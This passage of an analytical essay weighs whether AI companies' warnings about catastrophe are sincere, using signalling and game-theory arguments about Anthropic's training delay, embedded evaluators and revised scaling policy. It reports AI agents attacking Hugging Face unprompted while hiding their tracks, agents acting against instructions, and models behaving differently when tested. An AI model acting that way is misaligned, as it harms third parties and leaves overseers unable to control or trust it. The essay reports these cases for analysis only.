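If being believed is worth 5, only the prediction about the test network separates sincere speakers from insincere ones. Even a sincere speaker expects the other predictions to fail, and would lose more by making them than being believed is worth. A speaker who correctly predicted extinction also couldn't get credit for it, because no one would survive.

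Amodei made a dated prediction in his essay of 12 September 2026 (in French in Puel 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being asked to, organising themselves and hiding their tracks. Amodei wrote that he feared such a swarm would be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027.

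He risks more with this prediction than with a p(doom), since the deadline will probably arrive while he is still running a public company. But he predicted only that a swarm would be able to seize the internet, so if the internet is still working in late 2027, he can say that safeguards or luck prevented a seizure. He might even be right, because he made the prediction while urging the industry to slow down, and people could prevent a seizure by heeding his warning.

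A sceptic would add that the alarming example came from Anthropic's main rival. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei also mentioned incidents at Anthropic in the same essay.

Companies could make predictions that outsiders can test. For example, Anthropic could forecast that its agents will seize most of the machines on a sealed network of a stated size by a stated date, and let an outside laboratory run the test. It could also publish many smaller forecasts. If a company gives each of 40 unrelated events a 25% chance, about ten should happen. If only one does, listeners will know that the company exaggerates.

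An admission that a company's own safety work falls short is harder to explain as advertising. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. He wrote that Anthropic's alignment and security had not yet met the standard it wanted for its next generation of models, in a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Outsiders can only partly check this admission, but Anthropic can't quietly withdraw it, and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it. A company that only wanted to look powerful and careful would do better to say that the danger is great but the company has it under control.

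Still, Amodei described the shortfall together with the remedy, so a reader could finish the passage thinking better of Anthropic. Hubinger offered no such reassurance when he wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His admission is therefore better evidence of fear, although Amodei has far more authority to speak for the company.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

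Actions can cost a company more than words. In April 2026, Anthropic gave up some sales by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's hacking abilities. It instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own software first. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

Outsiders could check how dangerous the model was. The partners used it on their own code, and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests. Anthropic also couldn't have quietly reversed its decision, because customers would have noticed a general release.

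The motive is much harder to check, because a company with no fear of catastrophe might have done the same. The model was expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might have struggled to serve the public anyway. Companies often launch expensive products with large customers first, and withholding this one drew press coverage around the world. The restriction also made it harder for competitors to copy the model by training their own on its answers.

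Even if Anthropic imposed the restriction out of caution, it may not have been thinking about extinction, since any software company would dread being blamed for a wave of hacked hospitals and banks. The restriction is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed what it said about hacking, but much weaker evidence that it believes AI could kill everyone. It supports the second belief only to the extent that people who take one danger from AI seriously also tend to take the other seriously.

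### Outside evaluators inside the company

In the September essay, Amodei also promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who have nearly the same access inside a company as its employees. According to Nolan, Amodei said they would work at Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and would publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

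Until recently, outside assessors often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing company Apollo Research, lists problems with this approach. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the paper's conclusion, but none of these points depends on that interest.

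Embedded evaluators should worry an insincere company more than a sincere one. If Anthropic's managers privately joked about extinction, or denied the safety teams resources while praising them in public, evaluators who talk to employees every day might find out. A company with nothing like that to hide would face mostly inconvenience and some risk of leaks. But employee-level access doesn't usually include board meetings, so evaluators could learn a lot about how Anthropic behaves without hearing what its directors think.

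Anthropic took its first step within a week, when *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. For Anthropic, that is about $200 million a year, or roughly one day's sales at its August rate. The expectation isn't binding, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

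Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had since begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture fits that description less well than METR does, because it makes money by helping businesses to adopt AI.

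METR sent six people to Anthropic, where they have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some power to do this is reasonable, since a full account of a security hole would help thieves. But it means METR doesn't fully control what it publishes, and how much that matters depends on how narrowly Anthropic uses the power.

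A month before METR's team started, Gyges (2026) answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

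These objections are serious if the evaluators are meant to restrain Anthropic, and somewhat less serious if they are only meant to reveal what it believes. Six people can't police a company of that size, but they may not need to see everything to notice if its managers don't take the danger seriously. People who work at METR presumably worry about AI themselves, which gives them a reason to expose a company that was faking its concern, though their friendships may also make them lenient. Anthropic could hardly expel them quietly, because they would be free to talk about it.

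Inviting evaluators also soon became less of a sacrifice. Later in September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. After rivals made a similar pledge, inviting evaluators no longer distinguished Anthropic much, though how much access it gave them still could.

After Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger commitment. If the later phases don't provide the promised access, Altman will have received two months of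 credit for something OpenAI never gave.

### A six-week delay and a two-week wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

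It matters that no incident prompted the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier paused training after AI agents took real-world actions against instructions. Those pauses were weak evidence that the companies feared catastrophe, because almost any company would stop to repair a system that had just attacked strangers. Roon, a commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". A company that acts before anything goes wrong is more likely to be afraid, though outsiders have only Amodei's word that nothing had gone wrong before this delay.

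Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He conceded in a footnote that smaller research projects would continue and make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the delay achieves much less than that. In the model of AI progress used by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If that research drives most of the progress, Anthropic may also have lost less of its lead than Amodei implied.

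Archimedes, a reader of the LessWrong post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its computers for their later training, in which case the gap would have occurred anyway. Another reader replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle. That is a good reason to doubt that the delay is fake, but it doesn't address the suspicion that the delay is real and convenient for Anthropic.

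Security is also convenient for a company that has never worried about extinction, because it helps stop thieves from copying a model that was expensive to train. In the earlier formula, being believed was worth 30 and each week of delay cost 10, so a three-week delay was long enough to deter a disbelieving company. If each week of delay also gives any company security improvements worth 4, the net cost falls to 6 a week and the minimum delay rises to five weeks. A six-week delay then still distinguishes companies that believe their warnings from those that don't. If the improvements are worth 6 a week, the minimum rises to seven and a half weeks, and a six-week delay is too short.

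Investors didn't treat the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reports. At the company's offer-price valuation of $1.5 trillion, that rise is worth about $105 billion. Its total sales over six weeks, at the August rate, would be $7.5 billion, and the delay put only some of those at risk because Anthropic was still selling its existing models. The shares may have risen for other reasons, including rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. How strongly the delay shows belief also depends on the cost Anthropic expected when it made the decision, not on how traders reacted afterwards. But if companies learn that announcing a delay raises their share price, the next delay will be much weaker evidence.

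Anthropic also had critics to win back. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. Days before its stock-market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Anthropic depends on recruiting people who fear AI, so it would want to repair its standing with them whatever its leaders thought.

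Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Keeping that promise could be expensive. But he didn't name a standard that outsiders could apply, so if training starts on schedule, they won't know whether Anthropic met a demanding target or lowered it. METR's team could probably confirm whether pretraining had started, and perhaps how the company reached its decision.

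The essay's other new measure was a waiting period. Companies increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to forbid this for 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. Until such a law passes, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

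BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 or more to pressure from investors to keep up. A legally required wait would also slow Anthropic's rivals, while a voluntary one slows only Anthropic, so a company that believed its warnings could reasonably choose the shorter wait for itself. But an unworried company could easily accept a 14-day wait too. Companies usually spend some time testing a new model before they rely on it, so part of the wait may add no delay.

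Lifland nevertheless takes the wait more seriously than the delay. Using a model, his group estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would push the first back by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

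The wait recurs, so it works like an instalment cost, which the sender can stop incurring. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and decides for itself which models advance the frontier. It could let the practice lapse by judging that a new model was only a modest improvement, and few outsiders could dispute that judgment. Embedded evaluators might notice, which is one way their presence makes Anthropic's other signals harder to fake.

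Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. A listener should count the times Anthropic chose revenue as well as the sacrifices Amodei would list.

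### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The companies would agree on the limits together, and each would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing one. Altman and Brockman say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

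On its own, the proposal is close to cheap talk. OpenAI gives up nothing unless rivals agree, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. A worried company might propose such limits because it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. But a company might also propose them without being worried, because it expected the negotiations to fail or hoped to hold back a competitor about to overtake it. Its behavior would show which kind of company it was only when an agreement was close and it had to decide whether to sign.

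OpenAI had already given something up, though, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures earlier that month. Perplexity, the measure he wants companies to use for shared limits, shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and both numbers fall as models improve.

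Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting "a real cost to itself". It is a sunk cost, since OpenAI can't take the numbers back. But a company that wasn't worried about catastrophe would lose about as much by publishing them as a worried one, and might gain as much goodwill. Publishing the figures also makes a company look good if it is doing well at pretraining.

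Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a measure of overall capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

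Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but it remains just as capable. If a company can evade a limit with almost no sacrifice, it can sign the agreement whether or not it believes the danger is real, so signing wouldn't reveal its beliefs.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

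Anthropic may have a commercial reason to dislike Pachocki's measure, if it would restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. But the comparisons between OpenAI's models don't depend on Kaplan's motives. He also admitted that Anthropic's training environments had caused trouble, which weakens the suspicion that he was only defending his company.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

OpenAI's proposed limits resemble a promise that Anthropic once made by itself. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels that each required certain precautions. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level before the precautions for it were ready, and to resume only once they were. Except in extreme emergencies, the promise applied regardless of what competitors were doing.

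A promise like this hurts a company only if the company breaks it, and a company that doesn't believe its own warnings is more likely to do so. But Anthropic didn't deposit money or sign a contract that outsiders could enforce, so it risked only its reputation.

The policy did affect how Anthropic behaved. In May 2025 the company applied its third-level precautions for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But a revision in October 2024 had already weakened the promise to pause by allowing Anthropic to lower its precautions if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without them.

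In February 2026 the third version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it was ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review of some reports. Kaplan told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense while its competitors raced ahead.

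The change hurt Anthropic only slightly. Critics accused it of abandoning its central safety pledge, and the decision may have contributed to some safety researchers' later break with the company. But no regulator fined it, no customer could claim compensation, and its business grew rapidly. Investors valued it at $380 billion that February and $965 billion in May.

The penalty for breaking the promise had also failed to keep up with the cost of keeping it. At the end of 2023, Anthropic's sales were running at around $100 million a year, or about $8 million a month. By the end of 2025, they were about $775 million a month. Even if the reputational penalty had grown tenfold in those two years, it would have fallen far behind. A promise meant to distinguish between companies for several years therefore needs a penalty that grows with them, such as a fixed share of revenue.

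The 2023 promise may have been sincere despite the revision. A company that never meant to keep the promise would have rewritten the policy when it became inconvenient, but so would one that had expected rivals to follow its example and found that they didn't. Anthropic at least announced the change and explained it, rather than quietly ignoring the old text. Still, anyone who treated the promise in 2023 as strong evidence that Anthropic believed its warnings overestimated how much breaking it would hurt the company.

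### How companies kept their White House promises

Anthropic's policy was specific enough for outsiders to notice when it changed. Many promises are vaguer, including the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House starting in July 2023. These included testing for safety, protecting model weights, and researching risks to society. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

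Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on them, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to supplement their own reading. A company got a point for an indicator only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

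| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83.3%, or 25 of 30 |
| Average company | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13%, or 4 of 30 |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues accept that this commitment poorly suited some of them, such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business wasn't training frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest overall scores, all at least 60%.

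The scores measure what companies showed the public, which may differ a lot from what they did, so a zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish reports on their models' abilities and risks, but for most other commitments they hadn't promised to publish any proof. Silence about security can be sensible, because describing defences may help attackers.

The scores are poor evidence of belief. Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement, also did better than most. Large companies publish more documents and employ more people to write them, so size could explain much of the pattern. OpenAI scored highest for a period in which Jan Leike complained that it had denied his safety team the resources it had promised. A checklist of public documents can easily miss a broken promise like that.

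The study does show that a vague promise can do little to distinguish one company from another. If outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise, the company faces no penalty for breaking it, so any company can sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show compliance, and that companies report on what they have done. Amodei's promise to extend the training delay if progress disappoints him would not meet that standard.

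### People who gave up their jobs or shares

Some of the most expensive signals have come from individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which he expected to cost him about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

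After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the threat, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal is just as strong as evidence of his sincerity, because he expected to lose the shares at the time. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have had little reason to risk so much for the freedom to talk about it.

Jacob Coxon gave up wealth he could have had by staying at Anthropic, while Kokotajlo risked wealth that was already his. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, meaning before he had worked there long enough to own them. Anyone who leaves that early loses their shares, whatever their reasons. His loss may still have been large, because a huge share offering was weeks away, but the public doesn't know how many shares he had been due to receive.

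Both decisions do well on most of the four questions. Leaving lets a researcher who fears AI stop helping to build it, a benefit an unworried colleague wouldn't get. Anyone can confirm that a resignation happened, though not always what the researcher gave up, and nobody can quietly reverse one. Resigning can also bring rewards. Coxon's announcement drew over 100 million views, and he later spoke at the protest on the day of Anthropic's market debut. But fame as a critic of AI probably pays much less than a frontier company does.

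Such a sacrifice is much weaker evidence about the employer. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in protest in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation is 95%. If the company's leaders shared the fear and had hired enough worried people to double each employee's chance of resigning, the figure would be 99.8%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.05, so a single resignation is almost no evidence of what the leaders believe.

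An employee's reasons for leaving may even be evidence against the employer's sincerity. Kokotajlo and Coxon left because they thought their companies were behaving recklessly, and they would have had less reason to leave if the leaders had shared their fears and acted on them. But leaders can share an employee's fears without acting on them as the employee would like, so a resignation in protest is better evidence of how a company behaves than of what its leaders believe.

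Coxon reported that executives are more frightened in private than in public. His sacrifice makes it more likely that he reported this honestly, but it doesn't show how many executives he had talked to. He may also have misjudged them, because a frightened person can mistake a colleague's polite agreement for fear.

A sacrifice by a chief executive would reveal more about the company. For example, Amodei could put a large part of his shares in a trust that would give them away if Anthropic started training its next model before METR had confirmed that the company met a published security standard. He would lose little by doing this unless he planned to go ahead without that confirmation.

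## Whether continued scaling shows that companies disbelieve their warnings

None of the leading AI companies has stopped building more capable models, which is the largest sacrifice they could make. Many critics treat this as proof that the companies' leaders don't believe their own warnings. In September 2026, *Saturday Night Live* mocked the contradiction between warning about AI and continuing to build it. A performer playing Dario Amodei said that the heads of the AI companies had talked it over and "do not condone what we are doing". The sketch ended with "I urge you to urge me to stop". According to Huamani, that line appeared on a protest sign outside Anthropic's headquarters in November.

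Economists call the reasoning behind the joke *revealed preference*. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 as a way to infer consumers' preferences from what they buy rather than what they say. Applied to AI, the argument is that anyone who believed the technology might kill everyone would stop building it, so the companies that haven't stopped must not believe it.

A choice reflects more than a single belief, though. Someone who goes out without an umbrella may expect a dry day, not mind getting wet, or not own an umbrella. The argument about AI companies works only if a company that believed its warnings would have no good reason to keep scaling, and no tempting bad one.

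### How often a frightened company would carry on

Continued scaling can be some evidence that a company disbelieves its warnings even if a few believing companies would also continue. Imagine 100 companies, half of which believe their warnings, and assume that all 50 disbelievers continue scaling. If 80% of the believers also continue, 40 of the 90 companies still scaling are believers, so the chance that any one of them believes its warnings is 44%. If only 20% of the believers continue, they are 10 of the 60 companies still scaling, and the chance is 17%. The table also includes a listener who starts out 80% sure that a company is sincere.

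| Chance that a believing company would continue | Belief after it continues, starting from 50% | Belief after it continues, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 44% | 76% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

People who disagree about what scaling shows therefore mostly disagree about the number in the first column. When Anthropic trains another model, someone who puts that number at 80% should hardly change their mind, while someone who puts it at 20% should change it a great deal.

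Each model after the first adds little evidence about whether a company believes its warnings, because a company that decided in 2021 that building AI was better than leaving it to others will keep reaching the same decision for the same reason. It would therefore be a mistake to repeat the calculation for every new model. Five updates at 80% would take a listener from 50% down to 25%, which is a larger drop than the evidence supports.

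People who feared AI and thought it wrong to build never founded AI companies. The frightened people who did found them had already decided that they could fear the technology and still build it, so most companies run by frightened people would probably keep scaling. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. He may have thought it useless to stop alone, or he may have wanted his rivals to wait for him. Either way, he started a company to build AI after warning about it for about a decade.

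### Why it might carry on

A company that believes its warnings may keep scaling because it expects less careful rivals to take its place if it stops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or put the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A company that expects others to build the dangerous technology anyway may continue so that it can help shape it.

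Whether that reasoning justifies continuing depends on how much Anthropic's safety research and example reduce the risk of catastrophe, and how much the competition it creates increases it. Nobody can measure either effect well. Suppose the risk would be 20% if Anthropic closed down. If its research and example subtract 3 percentage points and the competition adds 2 by making everyone hurry, staying open lowers the risk to 19%. If the competition adds 5 points instead, staying open raises the risk to 22%. Anthropic's leaders could be sincere about the danger and still misjudge which effect is larger, particularly since continuing makes them rich.

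Amodei also claims that a leading company has influence an outsider would lack. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He admits that it works best for the leading company and that being in the lead "also accelerates the field".

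Amodei also objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, so a 25% chance of disaster isn't a reason to stop if careful work can make it much smaller. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is a coherent position for someone who takes the danger seriously, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

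The race between companies can also trap people who would all prefer to stop. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed. In the example below, two companies each value survival and ordinary business at 100. A company that races while its rival stops takes 20 from the rival. If a catastrophe happens, both end up with nothing. Each number is a company's average payoff.

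| What the company believes | What it does | If its rival stops | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no danger | Stops | 100 | 80 |
| | Races | 120 | 100 |
| The risk is 10% if one company races, 20% if both do | Stops | 100 | 72 |
| | Races | 108 | 80 |
| The risk is 20% if one company races, 30% if both do | Stops | 100 | 64 |
| | Races | 96 | 70 |

If its rival is racing, a company does better by racing too, whatever it believes about the danger. An outsider therefore can't tell just from seeing two companies race whether either is afraid. If the rival stops, the company's choice depends on its beliefs. The most frightened companies would prefer to stop as well, while moderately frightened ones would still be tempted to keep racing.

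The value of an enforceable agreement to a company also depends on how much danger it sees. If both companies stop rather than race, one that sees no danger gains nothing, a moderately frightened one gains 20 and a very frightened one gains 30. A company that races only because it can't stop its rivals from racing should therefore push hard for rules that bind everyone. By that standard, OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024 is better evidence of disbelief than its continued scaling, and Anthropic's 2026 proposal to let the government block unsafe models is some evidence of belief.

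### How much risk the benefits could justify

Someone might also fully believe the warning and still think the risk worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out when that would be reasonable. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

In the simpler version of Jones's model, the AI raises consumption by 10%, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones estimates from American data that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, so a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of annual consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile. If the risk is 2% a year, the equivalent loss rises to 12%, and society should never switch the AI on.

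With a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should use the AI for a while and then stop, because life becomes more valuable to them as they grow richer. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra money adds less to their wellbeing, which economists measure with a risk aversion parameter, γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a total risk of 4%.

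In the fuller version, society decides once whether to accept a single risk of extinction. Jones considers cases where AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and where it immediately brings infinite consumption. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
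|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra wealth soon adds little to their well-being. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which are also what extinction would take away.

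Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is too high to accept in this model for money alone, unless γ is close to 1, but it is well within the limit if AI doubles the human lifespan. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is also just within that limit, although the phrase may cover more than extinction. Amodei does emphasise medicine in the September essay, where he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer. Someone who reasons this way could believe the warnings and keep building AI without contradicting himself.

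An important limitation of the model, however, is that it only compares using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting until safety research has lowered the risk may be better than either. Large benefits are therefore a reason to build AI eventually, not to build it quickly. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think losing all future generations would be far worse. One reader in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that this "massively overvalues options that risk extinction".

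Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk in the model. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, the added weight cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length. If AI lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the extra years. A result that extreme is a reason to distrust the model's treatment of the distant future, whether it lowers the acceptable risk or raises it.

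Even people who would accept the gamble should pay to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American economists typically assign to a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income, even counting only the interests of people alive today. In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

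A company that defends scaling by its benefits should still spend heavily on safety if it believes its warning and thinks the spending works. Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI withheld promised resources from his safety team is therefore better evidence that the company disbelieved its warning than the fact that it kept training models.

Jones averages over everyone's interests, but a handful of people make the decisions. His slides suggest that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, which would put them near the top row of the table. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also raises the possibility that the choice to deploy transformative AI may fall to a few individuals with "exceptionally low risk aversion". Such people could sincerely put the risk of extinction at a third and still continue. If they tend to run AI companies, the chance that a company that believes its warnings keeps scaling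 is nearer 80% than 20%.

### Reasons that also suit a disbeliever

A company that did not fear catastrophe could give all the same reasons, blaming China, claiming to influence the industry and promising cures for cancer, without changing its plans. A listener therefore learns almost nothing about Amodei's beliefs from hearing him offer such a reason. But a sound reason would also lead a sincere company to continue, so it raises the number in the first column of the earlier table no matter who cites it.

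Each reason implies how a company acting on it would behave. If Anthropic continues scaling only because of its rivals, it should slow down when it has a comfortable lead. If it continues for the sake of influence, it should use that influence even when doing so upsets customers or officials. A company that cited its rivals when it was behind and the benefits of scaling when it was ahead would seem to have decided to continue before finding a reason.

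The leading companies also help create the race they cite. ChatGPT's release made Google hurry, which then gave everyone else a reason to hurry. A company can't treat its rivals' speed as outside its influence when its own releases affect it. This objection is weaker for the second or third company in a field than for the first, since its rivals would probably keep racing without it.

A further objection is that leaders who are willing to gamble have no right to do it with other people's lives. A surgeon who thinks an operation with a 25% death rate is worth the risk still needs the patient's consent. The people running AI companies also stand to gain more than the rest of us. According to Huamani, Amodei's net worth rose from just over $14 billion before Anthropic's share offering to $22.7 billion on the afternoon of its first trading day. He gets a vast fortune as well as the cures that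 everyone gets if AI goes well, but loses no more than anyone else if it kills everyone. Even if he calculated his own interests honestly, he would therefore accept more risk than most of the public would.

Jacob Coxon's accusation of gambling is a serious charge, but it concerns the leaders' ethics rather than their sincerity. It makes more sense if they do believe in the danger, since someone who points a gun they think is unloaded at another person is careless but isn't knowingly gambling with that person's life.

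### Anthropic's offer to pause if others did

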